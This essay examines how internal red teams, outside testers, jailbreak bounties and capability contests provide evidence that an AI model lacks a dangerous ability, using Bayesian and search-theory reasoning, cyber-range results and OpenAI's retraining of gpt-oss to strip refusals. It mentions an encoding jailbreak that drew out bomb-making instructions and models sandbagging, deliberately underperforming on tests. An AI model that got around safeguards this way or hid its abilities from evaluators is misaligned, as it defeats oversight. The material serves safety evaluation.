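# Open bounties and internal red teams as evidence that an AI model cannot do something

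## What it means to show that a model cannot do something

AI developers and the governments that oversee them sometimes need evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a company's computer network without human help. No one can yet confidently determine what a model cannot do by inspecting its internals, so the usual evidence is a report that people tried to make the model do the dangerous thing and failed. These people may be the developer's own staff, invited outside experts, contestants competing to get the best performance out of a model, or members of the public seeking a bounty for breaking its safeguards. How much their failure proves depends on what access they had to the model and how they were rewarded.

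### Why failures prove less than successes

If a model takes over a test network once, and neither luck nor a leaked answer explains it, then the model can take over that network. A hundred failures don't prove that it can't, because the testers may have phrased the task badly, given up early or left out a tool that the model needed. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen (2020) told users of GPT-3, then a new OpenAI language model, that "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence," where sampling means running the model and reading its output. Most of the times that GPT-3 seemed to fail, Gwern eventually found a prompt and settings that worked, and concluded that "the failure was mine".

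When skilled people with time and good tools fail to get a model to do something, it becomes less likely that the model can do it. Testers do not need the proof that Gwern's remark, taken literally, would rule out. Gwern was also working with a model that simply continued whatever text it received, so phrasing mattered enormously. Current models follow plain instructions, which removes some of the ways a tester can go wrong. But developers now also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and testers can mistake a refusal for an inability.

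It is harder to show that a model cannot do something than to show that it can. In this debate, a model has a capability if it can do the task under at least one feasible way of prompting, equipping or further training it, so a single success is enough to show the capability. Ruling it out requires a claim about every feasible way, and nobody has tried most of them.

Elicitation means getting a model's best performance on a task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models, describes its own practice in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, which lists techniques such as prompts that encourage the model to split up a task, access to a command line, and choosing the best of several answers. Testers often also put the model inside a harness, or scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. According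 to AISI, research has found that elicitation improves performance about as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training. A tester who skips elicitation is in effect testing a much weaker model than a determined user would have.

### Inability claims and safeguard claims

An inability claim is the claim that the model itself cannot do a task, even with its safeguards removed and good elicitation. A safeguard claim is the claim that users cannot get a deployed system to do the task, whether or not the underlying model could. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda that grew out of a conference on AI safety, defines a model as the program that turns inputs into outputs. Its glossary defines a system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a user interface or content filters.

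OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra provides an example of each. The security company Irregular tested the model on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges in finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63% on Easy challenges, 30% on Medium and 39% on Hard, with no Elite challenge solved. The Elite result supports the inability claim that GPT-6 Astra cannot solve Elite challenges, but it is fairly weak evidence. The model did better on Hard than on Medium, so the labels seem to be a poor guide to what is difficult for a model, and there is no steady decline from which to infer a ceiling.

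The safeguard claim rests on refusal rates instead. In OpenAI's own tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. This rate doesn't measure how good the model's help would be if it complied. It also doesn't show that users cannot get that help, because the model did not refuse about one request in twelve. The full claim has to rely on OpenAI's other protections as well, such as its monitoring of accounts that it considers high-risk.

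If an inability claim is true, the matching safeguard claim follows, because users cannot extract what is not there. The reverse does not hold. Crossing the two questions gives four situations:

| | Users can get past the safeguards | Users cannot get past the safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The model is able** | The ability is open to misuse | The ability exists, and only the safeguards hold it back |
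| **The model is unable** | Users get an answer, but it does not accomplish the task | Users get refusals, and there is nothing behind them |

A member of the public who meets only refusals cannot tell which situation in the right-hand column they are seeing, because the model may or may not be able to do the task. Anyone testing an inability claim therefore wants the safeguards off. In the bottom left-hand cell, a user can jailbreak the model and receive confident, detailed instructions that are useless. The safeguards have failed, but this can be mistaken for evidence that the model has the dangerous ability. A jailbreak refutes both the claim that the safeguards work and the claim that the model lacks the ability only when the output accomplishes the task.

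### What the claim has to name

No one can check either claim unless it specifies a model, a task, a standard of success, and the user's assumed skill and budget. A test that AISI published in December 2026 shows why.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports tests of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a cyber range, which is a simulated network for practising attacks. AISI spent five months building and securing the network, which belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it had no planted weak path for models to find. Each model started on a machine connected to the network, without login credentials for the company's domains, and had to gain administrative control of the research domain. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the test is evidence about what the models can do rather than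 what the public can get from them.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12.

So a statement about "OpenAI's models" would have been useless here, and sometimes even a model's name is too broad. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an earlier AISI range in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer checkpoint (a version saved at a different point in development) completed it in 6 of 10 and also solved a second range that no model had solved before, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Claims about "current models" go out of date even faster. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), no model had completed the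 institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April 2026. Zero Energy was then solved the first time AISI tested models on it. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that they had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

The task and the standard of success need the same care. In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) lists the institute's caveats. The goal was only to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of one administrator account. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no human or AI defenders responded to the attack. One Windows security feature was off because it worked badly in the simulation. A network configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was also small and had no cloud services or real users, unlike most organisations' networks.

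These caveats weaken the two Astra models' successes as evidence about attacks on real companies. But if GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same favourable conditions, it failed a test that was easier than the test's builders intended, which is stronger evidence of inability than failure against a fully defended network would have been.

The result also depends on how much time and money the imagined user has. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, so at least six of its 11 successes took that long or longer. Had AISI stopped every run at 40 hours, it would have recorded at least six failures for a model that succeeds every time it is allowed to finish. GPT-6.2 Astra's median was 15.4 hours and $168, but a limit of one working day would still have cut off most of its successful runs.

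Skill matters as well as money. AISI notes that malicious users differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and their access to computing power. The models worked alone in the Zero Energy test. Zorz reports that AISI thinks a better harness, a larger budget or a human steering the model could all improve the results, and that it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The failures of GPT-5.6 Sol therefore directly support only the claim that, with its cyber safeguards disabled, working alone in AISI's harness and within AISI's budget, this model does not take over the research domain of this network. The claim that GPT-5.6 Sol cannot attack company networks goes far beyond the evidence.

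### Who does the searching

In internal elicitation, an internal red team of the developer's staff or contractors searches with privileged access. They can use a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, and they can train it further on the task. Such teams also test safeguards. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI re-ran jailbreaks it had found in earlier testing and ran new rounds of automated red-teaming, in which software generates the attacks. An invited expert team, such as AISI's, does similar work from outside the developer.

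An open capability contest, or elicitation bounty, pays outsiders for the best performance they can get from AI models on a set task. It draws on more people and a wider range of ideas than one company has. But contestants usually have no more access than ordinary customers, and if the model they are given refuses dangerous requests, they may fail because of the refusals rather than because the model lacks the ability.

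Jailbreak bounties reward outsiders for a jailbreak that meets a stated standard, such as a universal jailbreak, which works on all or nearly all of the forbidden questions in a domain. The idea comes from computer security, where companies have long paid for reports of flaws in their software. Song and colleagues write that such programmes are meant to get users to find and report vulnerabilities so that developers can fix them. This does not require anyone to estimate how many vulnerabilities remain.

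In a prompt competition, many people try to make models misbehave, and the organisers award prizes by rank or by number of successes. If prizes go by rank, someone can win even if few attempts succeed, so the useful evidence is how many attempts a success took and which kinds of misbehaviour nobody managed to produce.

A null result is a search that ended without finding what the searchers were looking for. The usual arrangements compare as follows:

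| Search | Who searches | Usual access | Reward | Claim that a null result bears on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal elicitation | The developer's staff and contractors | Safeguards off, further training possible | Salary or fee | Inability claim |
| Invited expert team | Government institute or specialist firm | By agreement, often more than the public has | Fee or public mandate | Either, depending on whether the safeguards are on |
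| Open capability contest | Anyone who enters | Usually that of a customer | Prize for the best performance | Inability claim, if refusals do not get in the way |
| Jailbreak bounty | Outsiders, sometimes by application | The system with its safeguards on | Payment for a jailbreak that meets the standard | Safeguard claim |
| Prompt competition | Large numbers of outsiders | One or more models with safeguards on | Prizes by rank or number of successes | Safeguard claim, for the behaviours on the organisers' list |

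The last column is easy to misread in public argument. A developer whose jailbreak bounty goes unclaimed has some evidence that its safeguards work, but almost none about whether the model behind them is dangerous.

### What depends on the answer

Developers use these results to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Song and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which the developer sets risk thresholds, often in terms of test results, and must act when a model crosses one, for example by strengthening safeguards. OpenAI's framework has a "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, and AISI believes the Zero Energy results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet it. If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, the results from the same range would not have supported that conclusion.

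A developer that wrongly believes a model cannot do something may release it with protections that are too weak. The error is worst when the developer publishes the model's weights, because outsiders can then remove the safeguards and keep trying to elicit the capability for as long as they like. Too much suspicion, however, delays useful models and wastes effort on unneeded protections. *The Singapore Consensus* takes up this "evidence dilemma" from an earlier international report: early precautions may turn out to be unnecessary, while waiting for clear evidence can leave society unprepared.

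Song and colleagues write that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or ...". Their document draws on an April 2025 meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, and its contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, writing in a personal capacity. Their example is a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when users put the request in an unusual encoding, a flaw discovered only after release. This shows that testers missed a way around the safeguards, but it is weak evidence on whether they misjudged what the model knew. De Zoete's surprise at Zero Energy is more relevant to inability claims, although it concerns a forecast about new models, not a failed search of an old one.

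The statement dates from 2025 and methods have changed since, but its logic holds whatever methods are current, because no finite number of failures rules out an ability that some untried method would bring out. Few release decisions require that certainty. A developer can act on a low probability that the ability exists, as long as it can roughly estimate that probability. The estimate depends on how likely the ability seemed before the search and on the detection probability, which is the chance that these particular searchers would have found the ability if it existed.

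## How much a failed search should lower the probability

Suppose evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and that their search would find the ability 60% of the time if it were there. Among 1,000 such models, about 300 would have the ability, and the search would find it in 180 of them. The search would find nothing in the other 820, but 120 of those would still have the ability. A failed search therefore lowers the probability from 30% to 120 in 820, or about 15%.

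In general, if p is the probability before the search and d is the detection probability, the probability after a null result is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

The top line is the chance that the ability exists and the search missed it. The bottom line is the chance of a null result for any reason. This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence, applied to a search that never reports an ability that isn't there. Some values:

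| Probability before the search | After a null result, d = 20% | d = 60% | d = 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 8% | 4% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 26% | 15% | 2% |
| 70% | 65% | 48% | 10% |

A failed search lowers the probability that a model has a capability, as long as the search had some chance of finding it. But if a search has only a 5% chance of finding a capability that exists, its failure lowers a 30% probability to just 29%. The common saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is false if taken literally, but it is close enough for a search this weak.

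The bottom row matters when an earlier model already had the ability. For example, anyone testing a successor to the two Astra models on Zero Energy should start far above 30%. If the starting probability is 70%, even a failed search that would have found the ability 95% of the time leaves a 10% probability that the model has it. Lowering that probability to 1% requires a detection probability of about 98% when starting from 30%, and about 99.6% when starting from 70%.

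### From hours of effort to a detection probability

Evaluators rarely know d, but they usually know how long they searched. Relating the two is an old problem. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) traces optimal search theory to the US Navy's Anti-Submarine Warfare Operations Research Group, which needed an efficient way to find hostile submarines in the Second World War. The mathematician B. O. Koopman worked out much of the theory, and the U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) explains it for people who plan rescues.

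Koopman's simplest case is an aircraft flying at random over an area A, looking for a stationary raft. The crew sees everything within a strip of width W along the flight path and nothing outside it. If we divide a path of length L into n short pieces, each piece has a chance WL/nA of passing over the raft. The chance that every piece misses is then (1 − WL/nA)^n, which approaches exp(−WL/A) as n grows.

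The same steps work for hours spent trying to elicit an ability. If the ability exists and testers would find it at a constant rate of r per hour, then the chance that they miss it for T hours is exp(−rT), and

d = 1 − exp(−rT)

If searchers find the ability once per 2,000 hours on average, the probability that they miss it is 0.22 after 3,000 hours and about 3 in 10 million after 30,000 hours.

The chance that a search succeeds depends on how it is organised as well as how long it lasts. An aircraft flown at random that has swept a total area equal to the search zone has only a 63% chance of finding a raft there, because it has covered some places more than once and others not at all. After sweeping the same area along evenly spaced parallel tracks, an aircraft with an ideal sensor would be certain to find it. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, reaching a 79% chance takes almost twice as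 much flying at random as it does under those ideal conditions. Testers who each try whatever occurs to them and keep no shared record are more like the random aircraft.

The rescue literature contains a shortcut that understates the probability remaining after a failed search. In a U.S. Coast Guard example, an area has a 60% chance of containing the object, and the search has a 75% chance of detecting it if it is there. The Coast Guard gives the chance that the object is there after the search fails as 15%. This is the chance, judged before the search, that the object is there and the search misses it. That figure is useful for tracking probabilities across many areas, but the chance that the object is there given that the search failed is 27%, which is 15% divided by the 55% overall chance of failure. In the opening example, the same shortcut would give 12% instead of 15%, and the gap widens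 as p rises.

### When nobody knows the rate

The figure of 3 in 10 million is not credible. It assumes that the rate of finds is known, but testers looking for an ability that no one has yet seen do not know how hard it is to find.

A simple way to represent that ignorance is to spread belief about r over a gamma distribution, a family of curves over positive numbers that has a shape a, a rate b and a mean of a/b. Averaging exp(−rT) over this distribution gives the chance of a miss as

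(b / (b + T))^a

Take a = 0.5 and b = 1,000 hours. The mean is still one find per 2,000 hours, but the spread is wide. There is a one in ten chance that the true rate is faster than one find per 740 hours, and a one in ten chance that it is slower than one per 127,000 hours. The two assumptions give very different results:

| Hours without a find | Chance of a miss, rate known | Chance of a miss, rate uncertain | What is left of 30%, rate known | What is left of 30%, rate uncertain |
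| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 9% | 18% |
| 30,000 | 3 in 10 million | 0.18 | about 1 in 8 million | 7% |

The difference arises because hours without a find are also evidence about the rate. If the ability were easy to find, someone would probably have found it early. So after 3,000 hours without a find, testers should think that the ability either does not exist or is hard to find. Their estimate of the rate if the ability exists drops from one find per 2,000 hours to one per 8,000. After 30,000 hours, it is one per 62,000. Another hour of the same work then has little chance of finding the ability even if it exists, so finding nothing barely lowers the probability that it does.

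With these numbers, the first 3,000 hours halve the chance of a miss. Halving it again takes another 12,000 hours, and a third halving takes another 48,000. Reaching a 95% chance of detection would take 399,000 hours, or about 200 years of one person's full-time work. If the rate were known, it would take about 6,000 hours, or three years.

These results depend on the spread of belief as well as its mean. With a = 5 and b = 10,000 hours, the mean is the same but belief is much more concentrated, and the chance of a miss after 30,000 hours is about 0.001 instead of 0.18. Two evaluators could agree on the average difficulty and the hours worked but disagree by a factor of almost 200 about how likely a miss was. More hours of the same kind won't settle that disagreement quickly, but evidence from earlier searches might, if it shows how long comparable abilities took to find.

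The rate is often uncertain because different methods would bring out different abilities. Search planners handle this by dividing the sea into cells. Each cell has a probability of holding the object and a probability that the search will detect the object if it is there, which depends on the effort spent in that cell. To get the overall detection probability, planners multiply the two probabilities for each cell and add the results.

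For an AI model, the cells could be methods of elicitation. Suppose that if the ability exists, there is a 50% chance that good prompts are enough to bring it out, a 30% chance that it also needs a harness with tools, and a 20% chance that only further training would reveal it. A team does very thorough work on prompts (95% detection), a fair amount with tools (50%) and no training. Its overall chance of detecting the ability is 0.475 + 0.15 + 0, or about 63%, so a failed search lowers the probability that the ability exists from 30% to 14%. Further work on prompts that raised detection there to 99% would lower it only to 13%. If the team instead ran enough training experiments to reach 50% detection in the third cell, it would fall to about 10.5%.

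The failed search also changes where to look next. If the ability exists, the chance that only further training would reveal it has risen from 20% to 53%, because no one has tried further training yet.

*The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* includes a proof that, for a target that stays put, an optimal search plan's true detection probability converges to one as search time goes to infinity. The limit can only hold if the plan eventually puts effort into the right cell and the sensor works there, but a team without permission to train the model will never search the third cell, however long it works. A plan's true detection probability can also differ from the one its planners believe it has, and developers can only report what they believe.

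### Searches that fail together

Hiring a second team raises d only if that team can find things the first would miss. Suppose each team has a detection probability of 60%. If they are independent, so that one team's miss tells you nothing about whether the other will miss, both miss with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the initial 30% falls to about 6% after both searches fail. But if the second team has every blind spot of the first, it misses whatever the first one missed, and the probability stays at 15%, where it was after the first team's search failed.

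Real teams are only partly independent. They may use the same harness, know the same published techniques, or misread the task in the same way. If the model refuses a thousand contestants for the same reason, their failures provide less evidence than a thousand independent failures would.

In the well-documented search for Air France Flight 447, investigators tried to estimate how much each failed search should lower the probability that the wreck was in the area searched. The plane crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. Each of its two flight recorders carried an underwater beacon, and two ships listened for the beacons for 31 days without hearing either. Two sonar searches of the ocean floor also failed. In July 2010 the French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, asked a team of analysts to work out where the wreck probably lay, given the failed searches.

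In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014), Stone, Keller and colleagues estimated a 0.9 chance that the ships would detect a working beacon within range, and a 0.8 chance that any one beacon had survived the crash. If the two beacons survived or broke independently, the chance of detecting at least one was 0.92. If they shared the same fate, it was only 0.72. The team gave the shared-fate case three-quarters of the weight and used 0.77. Suppose two AI searches each have a 60% chance of detecting a capability, and we give three-quarters of the weight to the case where they succeed or fail together. If both fail, a 30% probability that the model can do the task drops to about 13%. One failed search would lower it to about 15%, and two independent ones to about 6%.

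Even 0.77 was far too high an estimate of the ships' chance of hearing the beacons. The wreck lay in an area that the ships had covered thoroughly. When the BEA tested a recovered beacon with a fully charged battery, it made no signal, so both beacons had probably failed in the crash and the ships had almost no chance of hearing them. The analysts had doubted that the beacons were working and had drawn a second map that assumed neither beacon worked. The wreck lay in a high-probability area of that map, and the 2011 search found it after a week.

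Stone (2014), in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*, wrote that one calculation covering both the wreck's location and the state of the beacons would have been better than two maps. That calculation would also have given a probability that the beacons had failed.

An AI evaluation can also miss an ability because the evaluation itself is faulty. A bug in the harness may break a tool the model needs, or refusals may look like failed attempts. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a fault that would prevent the search from finding anything, and a working search would detect the ability 95% of the time. The overall detection probability is then 76%, so a null result lowers a 30% prior probability that the model has the ability to 9%, compared with 2% if the search were known to be working. The null result also raises the probability of a fault from 20% to 26%. Extra effort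 barely helps, because the probability would still be 8% even if a working search were certain to detect the ability. At that point, checking the harness for a day is more useful than searching for another month.

Stone and colleagues made a similar allowance for the search of the sea surface, in which aircraft and ships found no debris for almost six days. They thought an effective search was so unlikely to find nothing for that long that they put the probability that it had been ineffective, for unknown reasons, at 0.7. They had good grounds for suspicion, but they chose the number after they knew that the search had failed. AI developers would do better to write down such a number before testing starts, because a developer that wants to release a model can easily persuade itself afterwards that its search was sound.

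### The rule of three

The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, needs no prior probability. If something has not happened in n independent trials, a 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n. This bound is the rate q at which n trials would pass without the event only 5% of the time, so (1 − q)^n = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, q is about 3/n when n is large. After 300 failed attempts, the upper bound on the success rate is about 1%.

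The logic also works for unbroken success. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 finished runs on Zero Energy give a 95% lower bound of about 78% on its true success rate. (The shortcut would give 75%, as it is a little rough for so few trials.)

The rule bounds the success rate of attempts like the ones in the test. Even a low rate can let many attacks past a safeguard if there are enough attempts. If 1,000 jailbreak attempts all fail, the bound is 0.3%, but a service that receives a million such attempts a day could still let through 3,000 of them.

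A more serious difficulty is that the trials have to resemble future use. This is roughly true of drug trials, since later patients are much like the earlier ones. But people who attack an AI system look for its weak points, and once one of them finds a jailbreak, others can copy it. The trials also have to be independent, and running one prompt 1,000 times mostly provides evidence about that prompt.

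For inability claims the rule is even weaker, because it covers only the methods that testers tried. Three hundred failures in one harness imply a success rate of at most about 1% in that harness, but the model could still succeed every time in a better one. The bound applies to the success rate, not to the probability that the ability exists. Estimating that probability still requires p and d, and d depends on how likely this harness was to bring out the ability.

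### A model of tests for dangerous capabilities

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, apply similar mathematics to a programme of tests run as AI systems improve. They place danger on a single scale, from 0 to 10 in their examples, and order the tests by the level of danger each can detect. At each level the tests have a sensitivity, which corresponds to the rate of finds per hour. The evaluators estimate a system's danger as the highest level at which any test has detected it. Tests above the system's true level always come back negative, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

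The chance that a search misses everything between a given danger level and the system's true level is exp(−S), where S is the search's sensitivity added up over that range. This is the same formula as for hours of searching, with distance along the danger scale in place of time.

If the sensitivity has the same value k at every level, the estimate soon settles at about 1/k below the truth on average. Doubling the sensitivity only halves this gap. Evaluators also can't detect the gap from the trend in the estimate, because the estimate rises in step with the true danger, as an accurate one would.

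Bova and colleagues then set a danger threshold at level 5 and compare two testing programmes, one with four times the sensitivity of the other. If sensitivity is constant up to level 10, the weaker programme's chance of never detecting that systems have crossed the threshold is just under 0.1. They then let sensitivity drop to 0.1 above level 6, as might happen if evaluators lacked the resources to build harder tests. The weaker programme's chance of never detecting the crossing rises to 0.4, while the stronger one's is still around 0.1.

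The 0.4 can be reconstructed from the reported results, which fit a sensitivity of 0.5 for the weaker programme below level 6. Between levels 5 and 6 that contributes 0.5, and the four levels above contribute 0.1 each, so S is 0.9 and exp(−0.9) is 0.41. In the stronger programme, the single well-tested level just above the threshold contributes 2, which is nearly all of S. When the threshold is moved above the point where testing drops off, both programmes miss the crossing more than 80% of the time, however sensitive they are at lower levels.

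As Bova and colleagues point out, these numbers are illustrations, and no one has measured the sensitivities of real tests. They tried to sketch how to infer those sensitivities from published evaluations by the testing organisations Apollo Research and METR, but concluded that this is difficult and that their model's strong assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. One of those assumptions is independence, which failed in the Air France search. Their derivation assumes that failing all the harder tests gives no information about the chance of passing an easier one. If a single fault in the harness affects every test, the chance of missing the crossing is higher than the formula gives.

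A developer that wants to show inability also needs an upper bound on what a system can do, and the highest danger anyone has detected is only a lower bound. Bova and colleagues leave upper bounds to future work, though they expect them to need only a minor variation of their approach. That may well be true of the mathematics, but estimating the test sensitivities to put into it will be much harder, because an upper bound is only as reliable as the evidence that the tests would have detected anything above it.

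### Choosing p and d with care

Engineers who assess safety-critical software face a similar problem, since they must argue from a long run without failures that future failures will be rare. Some of them use conservative Bayesian inference, which *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, and the method gives the least favourable result across all prior distributions that fit those beliefs. The method can also show when testing cannot demonstrate the required level of safety, and the paper cites work that identified such circumstances for road tests of self-driving cars.

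Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derived worst-case probabilities that software will run without failure, treating each run as a trial with the same unknown chance of failure. This approach suits a safeguard claim quite well if the attempts in the test resemble later ones, because a jailbreak is a failure of deployed software.

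Evaluators can apply the same idea to a search for a capability. Suppose they will commit only to a 30% chance that the ability exists and, if it does, an 80% chance that their methods would find it at a rate of at least once per 1,000 hours. They have no view about the remaining 20%, so the worst case is that their methods would never find it there. After 3,000 hours, the chance of a miss if the ability exists is then 0.2 + 0.8 × exp(−3), or 0.24, and the 30% falls to about 9%. More hours of the same work can never bring it below about 8%. The figures match those in the example with the faulty harness because, in the worst case, methods that evaluators have no view about are no better than broken ones.

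To get below that floor, evaluators need better grounds for believing that the search works. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) set out the requirements in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm. When that argument rests on a model's inability to do something, evaluators must show that they identified every relevant capability and that their tests cover all of them, or at least that failure on the existing tests strongly predicts failure on the missing ones. The tasks must be realistic enough to predict behaviour in deployment. Evaluators must also show that they elicited close to the model's best performance, and that the model was not sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming.

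A search can miss a capability the model has if any one of these four conditions fails. If each has a 90% chance of holding and they are independent, all four hold only 66% of the time. Even a search that always finds the capability when all four hold would then lower an initial 30% probability only to 13% if it found nothing. If the conditions hold or fail together, they all hold 90% of the time, and the same failed search would lower the probability to 4%. Dependence helps here because there are fewer separate ways for a condition to fail, but it does harm when two teams are meant to back each other up, because one shared fault can defeat both.

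Balesni and colleagues warn that current methods of reaching numerical probabilities for such cases "would very likely be miscalibrated", which is a good reason to distrust a figure like 2% from a developer that has guessed both p and d. But a developer that releases a model after a failed search has still relied on some view of how likely the search was to succeed, and writing the number down lets others challenge it or replace parts of the guess with data. Researchers can measure d directly by planting a known ability in a model and having testers look for it, and records of a search can help to estimate how much it left unexplored.

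## How internal teams search for a capability

A thorough internal search has roughly eight steps, and several of them need access that the public lacks.

| Step | What the team does | Can an ordinary customer do it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat model | Describes who might misuse the model, how, and against whom | Mostly, though some attack methods are secret |
| Task suite | Picks tasks that stand in for the dangerous one and keeps some back for the final test | Partly, because some tasks are too sensitive to publish |
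| Helpful-only model | Trains away the refusals | Only if the weights are public |
| Prompts and harness | Improves the instructions, tools and memory | Yes, often without seeing the model's full reasoning |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further on similar tasks | Only if the weights are public, or within limits the developer sets |
| Repeated attempts | Runs each task many times | Yes, at a price, until the developer blocks the account |
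| Transcript review | Reads the failed runs to find out what went wrong | Only for the customer's own runs |
| Threshold | Compares the best result with a level set in advance | Anyone can compare, but the developer decides |

### Choosing an attacker and tasks

OpenAI documented one such search unusually well for gpt-oss, a model it released in August 2025 with public weights that anyone could retrain. Testing only the released version would have missed what a determined attacker could do by retraining it. So in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) first tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity.

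The threat model was an attacker with technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build such an AI model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. The choice of attacker determines how hard the team has to search. If the team fails to find the capability at this level of effort, that is good evidence that a small criminal group would fail too, but weaker evidence that a state with better data would.

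No one can test the dangerous act itself, so the team needs substitutes. In biology, most tests were harmless questions, such as where the mistake was in a laboratory procedure. For one new test, biologists with PhDs wrote down procedures they had used that were not online, then added errors for the model to diagnose. In cybersecurity, OpenAI used five simulated networks and capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), which are hacking puzzles with a hidden string as the answer. Wallace and colleagues thought that good results on the cyber tests would not prove that a model had reached OpenAI's "High" threshold, but that poor results strongly suggested it lacked key skills.

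### Getting the model to try

OpenAI made a helpful-only version of the model by training it further with rewards for complying with unsafe requests. The model kept its general abilities, and its refusals fell to nearly zero. On one set of questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model had scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. A tester with ordinary access would have seen only the zero, which was no evidence about what the model knew.

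Other obstacles are less visible than a refusal. In its guidelines for eliciting a model's abilities, METR (2024) recommends at least basic training in following instructions and using tools. It also recommends a harness that lets the model reason in writing, use a command line and manage tasks too long for its working memory. AISI's protocol adds practices from experimental science, such as setting a baseline, running a pilot study and reporting failed techniques so that colleagues don't repeat them.

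### Further training and repeated attempts

For biology, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss with a web browser and a mixture of specialist data. gpt-oss lagged furthest behind experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, so they had another model plant errors in published procedures to create training data. gpt-oss still fell short of the experts after this training.

For cybersecurity, the team trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. Scores on that test rose by less than the margin of error. On the simulated networks, every model the team tested scored 0% unless it received hints. The team also tried training on another model's successful solutions, and having gpt-oss choose the best of several possible next steps. Neither raised scores by more than four percentage points.

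A model that fails a task may also succeed if it tries again. By the rule of three, 300 independent attempts will very probably include a success even if each has only a 1% chance. Wallace and colleagues estimated from their results that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional CTFs. An attacker looking for flaws in open-source code could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live network probably could not. The attacker also has to recognise the successful attempt, which is easy when the answer is a hidden string and much harder when it is a laboratory procedure.

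OpenAI then compared the results with those of o3, an earlier model it had already judged to be below the High threshold. The retrained gpt-oss scored below o3 on the cyber tests and on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and it scored one point above o3 on the remaining one. On biology tests from the outside organisation SecureBio, the two models scored about the same. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field.

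Any mistake OpenAI made about o3 also affects this comparison. Wallace and colleagues noted that they might not have brought out gpt-oss's full ability, because their harness was simple and their training data was small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Still, their attempts to train gpt-oss make their results much better evidence of inability than a test of the released model would have been.

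### Deciding which failures count

When a run fails, evaluators have to decide whether the model reached its limit or failed because of a minor problem. METR's procedure is designed to help them decide. They first find and try to remove the main causes of failure on a set of practice tasks, then run the final test on different tasks.

METR calls a failure on the final test spurious if a bug cut off the model's instructions, the model refused, or it submitted an answer without checking it. Evaluators should fix the problem and run the task again, or count the run as a success. If the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept, and the evaluators' efforts on the practice tasks didn't fix this, the run counts as a real failure. Some behaviour is easy to correct for one task but might cause trouble on others, such as checking every step so carefully that the budget runs out. Evaluators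 can either fix these failures too or show that they tried a general fix beforehand.

In this procedure, evaluators deliberately lean towards giving the model credit. They try to estimate what it could do if they put in a moderate amount of extra work, without having to do all of that work.

The gpt-oss study shows how hard it can be to tell spurious failures from real ones. Wallace and colleagues found that the model often gave up too soon, mismanaged its time and made mistakes with the format of its tools, which they considered failures of general ability. METR's list of spurious failures includes giving up with plenty of budget left and getting simple formatting wrong, so an evaluator following METR might have patched some of those runs and continued. But METR's test for a spurious failure is whether a little training or a better harness removes it, and these failures persisted after a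 good deal of training. Two careful teams could therefore read the same transcripts and report different scores.

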